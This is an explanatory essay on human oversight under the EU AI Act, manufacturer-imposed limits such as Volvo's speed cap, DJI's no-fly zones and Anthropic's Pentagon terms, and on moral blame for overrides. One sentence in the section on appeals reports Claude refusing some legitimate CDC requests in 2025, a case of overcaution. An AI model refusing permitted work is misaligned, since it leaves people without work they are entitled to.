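An engineer might call the recruiter the software's operator, but the Act uses that word for companies and other bodies in the supply chain. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. According to RTR, the Austrian regulator, "users" are not among the Act's official actors. One person can still be both operator and user, such as a self-employed doctor who buys a diagnostic tool and checks its results. The Act's use of "operator" is not quite consistent, because its preamble calls for systems that respond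 to the "human operator", which must mean a person at the controls.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The recruiter's power to override therefore exists to protect applicants, and the Act treats it as a last safeguard.

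Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider can build the measures in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the overseer must be able to do five things:

1. Understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a system produces.
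3. Interpret the output correctly. The recruiter has to know, for example, whether a score of 80 means an 80 percent chance of doing well or a place above 80 percent of applicants.
4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Overriding affects one result, so a recruiter can interview an applicant whom the software ranked last and leave the other rankings alone. Stopping affects everyone the system is dealing with, which is why the Act calls for the system to halt in a safe state. A program that balances the pressure in a gas network, for instance, can't simply switch off.

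Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, here the employer, must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It may otherwise organise its staff and resources as it likes. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A recruiter's report that the software marks down women could supply that reason and lead to a suspension that extends well beyond one batch of applications.

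### Two people for a face match

The Act adds a check for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

A second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in ten. Only one false match in a hundred gets past both if their errors are independent. But if both have seen that the software is 98 percent confident, they may well trust it in the same cases, and the second person adds little.

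The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is wide because those authorities are among the most likely users of the technology.

### When the duties start

In July 2026 the EU postponed all of these provisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, moves the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the preamble, the causes were late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, still lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

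Older systems are exempt for much longer. If a provider puts its ranking software on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules do not apply to it until someone significantly changes its design. The provider can keep selling identical copies in the meantime. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for private employers. A recruiter could therefore spend many years using software that no one was required to make easy to override.

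The amendment also requires the Commission to decide by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people as well as the Act does. The Commission may then limit the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, for products covered by those laws.

### The technical standard

A phrase like "effectively overseen" leaves engineers many details to decide. The EU fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but a company that does so is legally presumed to have met the requirements they cover.

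The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an exceptional measure lets delayed AI standards skip their final vote if this comment stage goes well. If the measure covers the oversight standard, the final version could appear fairly quickly.

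The draft's table of contents goes further than the Act in some places. It divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, on overloaded overseers, on testing for automation bias, and on keeping biometric reviewers independent of each other. DIN describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI on the market, so it will probably do less about conditions in the employer's workplace. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a parallel international draft, whose comment period closed in February 2026.

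### An ability without a claim

Article 14 obliges the provider to make overriding possible, and Article 26 obliges the employer to give the recruiter the authority to do it, but neither article gives the recruiter a personal remedy if the employer withholds that authority. National authorities enforce these duties and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Anyone, including the recruiter, can complain to them.

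The applicant is in some ways better placed than the overseer. The GDPR generally lets people who face a fully automated decision with serious consequences demand that a human intervene, but the person who intervenes has no matching right.

Nothing in Article 14 or Article 26 forbids an employer from punishing a recruiter who overrides the software. An employer that disciplined everyone who departed from the ranking would find it hard to show that its overseers had "authority", and a regulator could fine it for that. But the fine would not reinstate a dismissed recruiter; reinstatement would depend on national employment law. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, so a recruiter who reports a breach to a regulator is better protected than one who only overrides the software.

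Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee automated decisions from dismissal and discipline for doing that job. The directive covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

But complete immunity would go too far. Most judges who overrode a risk algorithm made worse decisions than it did, and an employer must be able to act against a recruiter who overrides the ranking to keep out older applicants. A reasonable clause would protect overrides made in good faith and require the employer to prove bad faith.

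Throughput targets may discourage overrides even without punishment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends in its design principles for oversight that overriding should not harm the career of an overseer working under such a target. For example, a recruiter might have to clear 60 applications an hour. Accepting the software's ranking takes one minute, and overriding it takes five because the recruiter must write down a reason. Overriding one application in ten would stretch the hour's work to 84 minutes, which gives the recruiter a strong reason to agree with the software.

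### Can a safeguard be out of the overseer's reach?

A hard limit in a high-risk AI system seems to conflict with Article 14, which requires that the overseer be able to override the output "in any particular situation".

Many hard limits do not raise the problem. If pharmacists write a fixed rule that blocks one drug whenever a patient takes another, the software applying it is probably not an AI system under the Act, because the Act's definition requires the ability to infer.

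For systems that do count as AI, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five abilities, so a provider can argue that an override would do more harm than good. The purpose of Article 14 supports that argument, because oversight is meant to reduce risks, and the F-16's designers found that letting pilots interfere freely with a recovery could make a crash more likely. The draft standard also has a clause on cases where a human cannot technically intervene in real time. The Act itself limits what one overseer may do, since an officer who is certain of a face match may not act on it unless a second person confirms it.

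*Recital 73*, in the Act's preamble, gives a provider little support for locking out the human operator. It calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". Those constraints bind the system, and the same sentence calls for the system to respond to its human operator.

The Act is better read as allowing a hard safeguard in a high-risk system if the provider justifies it for the particular use. It should also matter whether the overseer can do without the system. If AI software blocks a prescription and the doctor can telephone the pharmacy instead, the doctor can still decide not to use the software. If the hospital dispenses nothing without the software's approval, the doctor no longer has that option, and the provider needs a much stronger justification. No court has had to rule on this, because the duties do not apply yet.

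### Cars and machines

Article 14 does not directly give drivers a right to override a system that limits their speed. The laws on vehicles, aircraft and trains are listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in those products. The oversight duty is not one of them. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under each sector's laws, but it need not copy them. Private motorists also aren't deployers, because the Act's definition excludes personal use. Drivers get their override from the EU's rules on speed assistance, which already let them override the system with the accelerator or switch it off.

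In July 2026 the EU moved machinery into the same group, so Article 14 will not apply directly to an AI-controlled factory robot. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational safety body Eurogip, notes that the Regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

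Those requirements include a firmer stop right than the AI Act's. The Regulation replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027 and requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device that workers can see and reach quickly. The device must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Releasing it must not restart the machine. Hand-held machines and machines on which a stop device would not reduce the risk are exempt. Otherwise, the manufacturer cannot argue that a stop device would be disproportionate.

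### Can people do what the Act expects of them?

A stop button helps only if the overseer knows when to press it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that having a human in the process makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so governments keep using it.

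Recent experiments support this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents working for them. They ran tests and inspected the results, but when a defect gave no visible sign, they did not carry out the particular check that could have revealed it. They were about equally confident on every task, though they caught far more defects on some than on others. A reminder about automation bias might not have helped them, because they believed they were checking. The study is small, and software defects are quite different from unfair rankings of applicants.

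Research on human oversight in everyday workplaces is thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. It also notes that researchers regard reviewing outputs as central to overseeing any AI system. But according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Leiden law professor Melanie Fink thinks humans are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, though they can give the people affected a hearing. Fink also thinks that officials who carry formal responsibility without the time or understanding to influence a decision are set up to fail.

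As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, but it only requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. Providers also control only some of the causes. A provider can put a warning on the recruiter's screen, but the employer decides how many applications the recruiter must get through.

Proving that the bias occurred is harder still. Suppose the software ranks 1,000 applicants and gets 50 of them wrong. One recruiter overrides exactly those 50, while another overrides 50 at random and catches two or three of the mistakes. Both override 5 percent of the rankings, so an inspector cannot tell them apart by that rate alone. The inspector would also need to know which rankings were wrong, and in hiring nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

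### Proposed remedies

Employers can partly measure how well overseers catch errors by planting some. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases that are known to be wrong. If a recruiter catches 10 of 50 planted mistakes, the employer learns that the check finds about a fifth of errors of that kind. The method can't measure how well the check finds kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

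Designers can also work on each part of oversight separately. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. If each step has an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one has, oversight stops only about half of all errors (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Making errors easier to see may therefore help more than improving the stop button. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests helping users recognise when the evidence in front of them cannot support their conclusion.

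Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of awareness of it. The draft standard's clause on testing for the bias is a step in that direction. Fink would define the goal of oversight in advance, give people tasks they do well, and not treat a human's presence as a reason to relax other safeguards. Green's proposal is the most demanding, because a public agency would have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using the algorithm, and then submit that evidence to democratic review.

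Green's test would rule out much of what companies now offer as proof of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes firms that assume an organisation chart is enough. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission forum, asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician had seen on the screen. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but these do not necessarily record what the overseer saw. The Commission must now write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and the guidelines could specify what evidence of oversight employers should keep and how they should treat staff who override the system.

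## May a manufacturer impose limits stricter than the law?

The AI Act requires companies to let people overrule certain products, but companies can also sell products that won't do things the law allows. Voters can replace a government that makes speed limiters compulsory, whereas a manufacturer that sets its own limit answers mainly to its customers, who may not have another product to buy.

### A car that stops at 180 km/h

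In March 2019 Volvo Cars announced a top speed of 180 km/h (112 mph) for all its cars, starting with model year 2021. By May 2020 every new Volvo had the cap. In most countries the cap blocks only speeds that are already illegal. The main exception is Germany, where long stretches of motorway have no speed limit and the cap prevents a Volvo driver from lawfully driving at 200 km/h.

Volvo wanted nobody to die or be seriously injured in a new Volvo, and had concluded that technology could not achieve this unless people also drove differently. Its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, wanted a debate about whether carmakers have the right, or even the duty, to install technology that changes drivers' behaviour, according to a press release from Volvo Car Japan (2019). Auto Express' *Volvo limits new cars to 112mph top speed* reports that the company chose 180 km/h (112 mph) as a compromise between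 safety and buyers' attitudes. German rivals such as BMW and Audi commonly limit their cars to 250 km/h (155 mph). CAR Magazine reports that Volvo acknowledged it might lose customers.

A car at 180 km/h has about half the kinetic energy it has at 250 km/h (180² ÷ 250² ≈ 0.52), so Volvo's cap could make a crash on an unrestricted motorway much less severe. It makes no difference on a 50 km/h street. Each new Volvo also comes with a Care Key, which lets the owner set a lower top speed before lending the car to someone such as a teenager. Volvo was still applying the cap to the ES90, an electric saloon it unveiled in March 2025.

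### Drones that would not take off

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, introduced no-fly zones in 2013, according to Leswing (2015). The drone compared its satellite position with a list of zones and would not fly in the most restricted ones. These included airports, power plants and government buildings such as the White House, according to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*, and the system also recognised temporary restrictions around wildfires. DJI compiled the zones itself. Pilots could unlock some of them by obtaining authorisation, according to DJI's guide for developers. A photographer with official permission to film near an airport could therefore need the manufacturer's permission as well.

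DJI has since made these hard limits advisory. It did so in Europe in 2024 and in the United States from 13 January 2025, when its apps began to show data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead of its own (DJI, 2025). Former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot sees an alert but can continue flying. On 17 November 2025, DJI announced that it would make the same change in all remaining countries, in phases.

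DJI defended the change by arguing that the system had always been "educational", never a means of enforcement, and that the new version returns control to operators. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a system that kept drones from taking off. The argument about control is stronger, since regulators already hold the operator responsible for where a drone flies.

The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) questioned whether some pilots can follow the rules at all, because an unauthorised DJI drone had just hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. The collision happened on 9 January, four days before DJI's removal of the blocks took effect in the United States, so the removal did not cause it. The blocks did not prevent this collision, but that does not show how many others they had prevented.

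### Copiers and software that refuse banknotes

Many colour copiers will not copy a banknote. They detect a pattern of small circles that central banks print on their notes, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn described in 2002 and named the EURion constellation. Image software uses a different check, the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which a group of central banks developed and manufacturers adopt voluntarily. Adobe built it into Photoshop CS in 2003, and customers learned of it in early 2004, when Photoshop rejected their scans of banknotes. The check was still in Photoshop two decades later.

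The law is often more permissive than a manufacturer's limits. In the United States, people may make a colour picture of a banknote if it is one-sided and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the size of the real note, provided they destroy the files afterwards. An art teacher could legally make a poster of a giant dollar bill under these rules, but the software receives only a scan of a dollar bill, just as it would from a counterfeiter.

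Here the manufacturers did not invent the limit. Public institutions wanted it and private companies carried it out, although no statute required them to.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplies a version of its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. Its terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have always forbidden two uses even where they would be legal: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these as purely contractual limits. Anthropic cannot enforce them technically and cannot see how the department uses the models. (A model's own refusal of a request is a different kind of limit.)

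In autumn 2025 the department demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

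On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, though some had up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

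Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, finding "ample support" for it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

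On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it likely to agree because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

Nobody in the California case disputed that the department may choose another supplier. The courts disagreed about what further action the government may take against a company that refuses its terms. Neither ruling settles whether Anthropic was right to insist on its two limits.

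### Settings that exceed the speed limit

Manufacturers can also set looser limits than the law does. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. An October 2025 update added a speed profile called Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Some drivers reported that it could exceed posted limits.

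Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information and said the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. Police seem to agree, since TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that owners have received speeding tickets with the system switched on.

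NHTSA also has a wider investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using the software. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, lists running red lights, driving the wrong way, using the wrong lane and errors at railway crossings, but not speeding.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition about speeding by Tesla's driverless taxis. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records the allegation that the taxis, about 1,000 of them, exceed the limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency must now decide whether to grant the petition. It cannot attribute the speeding to a human driver this time, because the allegation concerns the speed the automated system itself chose.

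Mecacci and colleagues' complaint that some carmakers in effect repeal traffic law applies fully to Tesla's Mad Max mode. The buyer's consent also excuses Tesla less than it excuses Volvo. Volvo buyers accept the speed cap when they buy the car, and it limits only their own freedom, whereas a Tesla owner who picks Mad Max also accepts a risk on behalf of pedestrians, who had no part in the purchase.

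### What speaks for private limits

The simplest argument for letting a manufacturer impose stricter limits is that a company may act on its conscience. Few people would say that a printer usurps the legislature when she refuses a lawful pamphlet that she finds vile. Malin Ekholm, who led Volvo's safety centre, said a carmaker "has a responsibility to help improve traffic safety". Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The argument is stronger when the maker is more closely involved in the act. A model that selects targets would be doing work that Anthropic trained it to do, whereas Volvo has little to do with any particular journey once it has sold the car.

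Manufacturers also fear having to pay for harm their products cause, and a cautious limit is an inexpensive way to reduce that risk. This motive explains the limits better than it justifies them, because customers may lose more than the company saves. If each year a flight block saved a drone maker €1 million in claims but cost 100,000 lawful pilots €20 each in lost time, customers would lose twice what the company gained.

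Protecting other people is a better reason for a manufacturer's limit. Limits on drones and copiers can protect airline passengers from collisions and shopkeepers from forged notes, and neither group has a say in how those machines are used. Volvo's stated goal is to protect people inside its cars, so its speed cap looks partly paternalistic. But paternalism is much less objectionable in a limit that an adult chooses to buy than in one the state imposes.

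Companies often also argue that the law has not caught up with the technology. DJI had no-fly zones three years before the FAA's first general rules for small commercial drones took effect in 2016, and Amodei made a similar argument about surveillance. This argument works only where lawmakers have not yet considered the question. German governments have debated a general motorway limit for decades without adopting one, so Volvo cannot claim that its speed cap fills a gap in the law there. The argument holds only partly for weapons, because the Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012 but first wrote it long before anyone proposed using language models in them.

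If a manufacturer sets a limit because no law yet covers the issue, it should review the limit once one does. DJI did something like this when it replaced its own map of U.S. flight zones with the FAA's.

### What speaks against them

Hegseth objected that the Commander-in-Chief and the people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute's response to the California ruling. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they may do with the technology.

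That concession narrows the dispute. If Anthropic may refuse to sell at all, it is not obvious why it should be barred from selling on terms the customer is free to reject. The Pentagon had accepted these terms and granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force. Thayer's worry about dependence remains, though, because a department that has built its operations around a product can't easily stop using it when the two sides disagree about terms, particularly during a war.

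According to Lawfare, the government also feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products to carry out the company's "private view of morality". Judge Lin found no evidence of sabotage, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession is only partly reassuring, because it implies that the department cannot fully inspect any of these models.

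The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software can regulate people much as law does. A firm can impose such rules without a vote, a published text or a court. This matters little when the firm is one among many, but more when it is dominant or the whole industry adopts the same rule, because customers then live under that rule much as citizens live under a statute.

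Carscoops' *Your Car Already Has The Hardware To Stop You Speeding* describes critics who question whether governments or manufacturers should dictate how people drive cars they own. This complaint is weak against Volvo, because owning a car does not entitle anyone to a faster one. It would be stronger against a maker that stopped owners from removing a limit themselves. It hardly applies to Claude, which customers license rather than own.

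Software updates let a company alter a product after the customer has paid. Jonathan Zittrain calls such products "tethered". DJI used an update to relax its limits and Tesla used one to offer a faster setting, but a company could also use one to impose stricter limits. An update that cut a 2018 car's top speed from 230 km/h to 180 would take away something its owner had bought. Volvo avoided this by capping only new cars. Anthropic could not have imposed stricter limits on the Pentagon this way, because the company undisputedly cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department has deployed it.

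### Can customers go elsewhere?

Defenders of private limits usually reply that nobody has to buy the product. How good a reply this is depends on the case.

| Company's choice | Where a customer can go | Effect on other people if customers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's 180 km/h cap | BMW, Audi and others | The fastest drivers drive another make |
| DJI's no-fly zones, before the change | Other drones, few of them comparable | Small, because most hobbyists stay |
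| Banknote checks | Some free software, but hardly any colour copiers | Small for copiers, larger for software |
| Anthropic's two limits | Other AI companies, after a transition | The Pentagon can get the refused uses elsewhere |
| Tesla's Mad Max profile | Another car, or a slower profile | Pedestrians stay exposed to every car that uses it |

Volvo's customers can switch to another manufacturer most easily. The Pentagon could also switch, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors", and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one. Switching still took time, so the President allowed a phase-out of up to six months. DJI's customers found it harder to switch, because for years few rivals matched its drones on price and quality. Buyers of colour copiers have almost no way to avoid the banknote check, because it is so widespread.

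The reply doesn't address the main problem in Tesla's case, because the children outside a school have the strongest objection to a car speeding past, and they are not Tesla's customers.

The reply also creates a problem for those who rely on it. If customers can easily go elsewhere, the limit is fair to them but does little to protect anyone else, because the people most determined to do what it forbids will leave. If they can't, the limit protects outsiders, but the company is exercising something close to public power. Volvo and Anthropic therefore have to justify their limits mainly on grounds of conscience, or by the hope that others will follow their example. The banknote scheme can claim to protect the public, but for that reason it needs public authority, and the cooperation of central banks is a weaker kind of authority than a vote in parliament.

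### When a private limit is easier to defend

Disclosure before purchase matters most, because a customer cannot consent to a limit they don't know about. Volvo announced its cap more than a year before applying it to every new car. Anthropic's two restrictions were in the military terms from the start. Adobe's customers learned of the banknote check only when they encountered it. Keeping the check's method secret is defensible because publishing it would help forgers, but that does not justify hiding that the check exists.

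The company should also give reasons that outsiders can test. The Pentagon, for example, runs its own tests on each new model, so it could find that Claude is reliable enough for a use the company has ruled out as too unreliable. A value judgment about surveillance cannot be tested this way, but the company can still state it openly so that customers and lawmakers can argue with it. A limit based on unreliability should end when the product becomes reliable.

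People with a legitimate need then require a way to appeal, such as the unlocking procedure DJI offered. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem once it learned of it.

But an appeal has to be fast enough for the work. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A phone call is fast enough for planning a surveillance programme but too slow for stopping an incoming missile. Requiring one would also put the company inside the chain of command, which was one of the government's main grievances. Agreeing on exceptions before deployment would have been better for both sides, as it was for New York's emergency vehicles.

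Companies have the least control over the condition that customers have real alternatives. A small manufacturer can assume that alternatives exist, but a dominant one cannot, and neither can a group of companies that adopt the same rule together. Dominant manufacturers and such groups should keep their limits close to the law or use limits set by an accountable public body. By this standard, DJI's change in the United States is an improvement, because the zones on the pilot's screen now come from the FAA. DJI could also have kept a hard limit around the runways of large airports, using the FAA's map and letting pilots with FAA permission fly there. That would have answered the complaint about private rule-making and kept most of the protection.

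A company should not tighten a limit on its own after the sale. If it discovers a danger that requires a stricter limit, it can offer the update and let the owner decline, or ask the regulator to order a recall, which gives the owner a public decision to contest. If an update loosens a limit that protects other people, a regulator should see it before it reaches the vehicles. Owners will usually welcome such an update, but people near an airport or outside a school cannot refuse it.

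## Who is to blame when one side overrides the other?

A manufacturer that sells a car with a speed limit the driver cannot override has decided in advance that the limit will always prevail. Where operators can override a safeguard, they decide case by case whether it prevails. If harm follows, people look for someone to blame. Blame here means moral blame, which people deserve for acting badly, and not legal liability, which can make a company pay for a fault even if no one was careless.

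### Six cases

Each side can override the other, whether the other is right or wrong, and each can fail to override when it should. In the table, a side is "right" if it correctly judged what the situation required.

| What happens | Example | Who seems to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The operator overrides a safeguard that was right | An impatient driver pushes through a soft limit of 50 and hits a pedestrian | The driver, unless the car gave misleading information |
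| The operator overrides a safeguard that was wrong | A driver pushes past a false limit of 30 on a fast road | Nobody for the override; whoever neglected the map for the false limit |
| The safeguard overrides an operator who was right | A hard limit with an old map slows a car on a fast road, and a lorry runs into it | Whoever neglected the map, or chose a hard limit knowing that maps go out of date |
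| The safeguard overrides an operator who was wrong | A hard limit holds the impatient driver to 50 | Nobody, since no harm follows, though the driver may deserve criticism for trying |
| The operator fails to override a faulty system | A driver supervising automated steering does not brake when the car misses a pedestrian | The driver, if there was time to notice and act; otherwise the maker |
| The safeguard fails to override a mistaken operator | Emergency braking does nothing as an inattentive driver nears a queue | The driver, and also the maker if it encouraged drivers to rely on the brakes |

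These verdicts assume that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have known that it might happen. A doctor who dismisses a drug alert unread and happens to be right therefore deserves more criticism than one who checks the patient's record, finds a good reason to override the alert and turns out to be wrong, even though only the second doctor's patient is harmed. Similarly, if 19 alerts in 20 are false, a nurse who dismisses the true one has reacted as most people would, and the managers who tolerated so many false alarms share the blame.

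Software can make both conditions harder to meet. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, trace this worry to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that people may be unable to predict or control programs that learn. This can create a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible. A gap can also arise when the software doesn't learn. If an authority raises a speed limit overnight and the carmaker updates its maps as quickly as anyone could expect, a crash the next morning may be nobody's fault.

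### Responsibility, authority and ability

Engineers have turned the requirement of control into a rule for dividing work between people and machines. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, take it from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues:

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

Authority is what the design or the organisation allows someone to do. Ability is what they can do, given their skill, information, tools and time. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.

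A driver has no authority to exceed a hard speed limit built into the car, and so isn't responsible for failing to. A recruiter who must clear 60 applications an hour has the authority to overturn any ranking but too little time to check one. Until the employer allows more time or moves the decision to someone who has it, it shouldn't blame the recruiter for every error that slips through.

Machines can have ability and authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only people can be responsible. So when a safeguard can overrule a driver, the engineers, managers and officials who gave it that power are responsible for its decisions.

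The rule would excuse a drunk driver if it were applied moment by moment, so the tracing condition bases blame on the earlier decision to drink. This works less well for someone supervising an automated car. People's attention tends to drift when they watch a machine that rarely fails, so a driver can lose the ability to step in even if they did nothing worse than switch on a feature the maker sold.

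### Responsible without an alternative

Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory lies behind the tracking and tracing conditions, hold that people can be responsible for doing the only thing they could have done, though the rule might suggest otherwise. In their view, responsibility depends on how the act came about. If it came from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons, the person is responsible for it, even if something in the background would have blocked any alternative.

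Three drivers are on a 50 km/h road in cars with a hard limit of 50. One is content to drive at 50 and deserves credit for keeping to the limit, even though the car could not have gone faster, because the limiter never had to act. An impatient driver with the pedal on the floor also does 50 but deserves no credit, because only the limiter kept the car legal. A driver rushing an ill passenger to hospital presses just as hard and is also held to 50. If the passenger dies because the trip took too long, this driver is not to blame for the delay.

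A harder case is a driver who also has an ill passenger but doesn't care, and drives at 50 without knowing that the car can't go any faster. This driver deserves blame for not trying to go faster. But Fischer and Ravizza's account of omissions implies that the late arrival is not the driver's fault, because pressing the pedal would have changed nothing.

A hard limit excuses people only for not doing what it prevents. All these drivers could still slow down, so none of them can blame the limiter after hitting a cyclist in fog at 50. The driver rushing to hospital could also have called an ambulance, and may deserve blame for not doing so if that would have been quicker.

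### The moral crumple zone

Public blame does not always follow these principles. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident with a complex machine, blame often falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

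One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when operators overrode a safeguard that had worked correctly. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted.

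Newspapers blamed the operators. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The operators had the authority to switch off the pumps but lacked the information they needed to decide well whether to do so.

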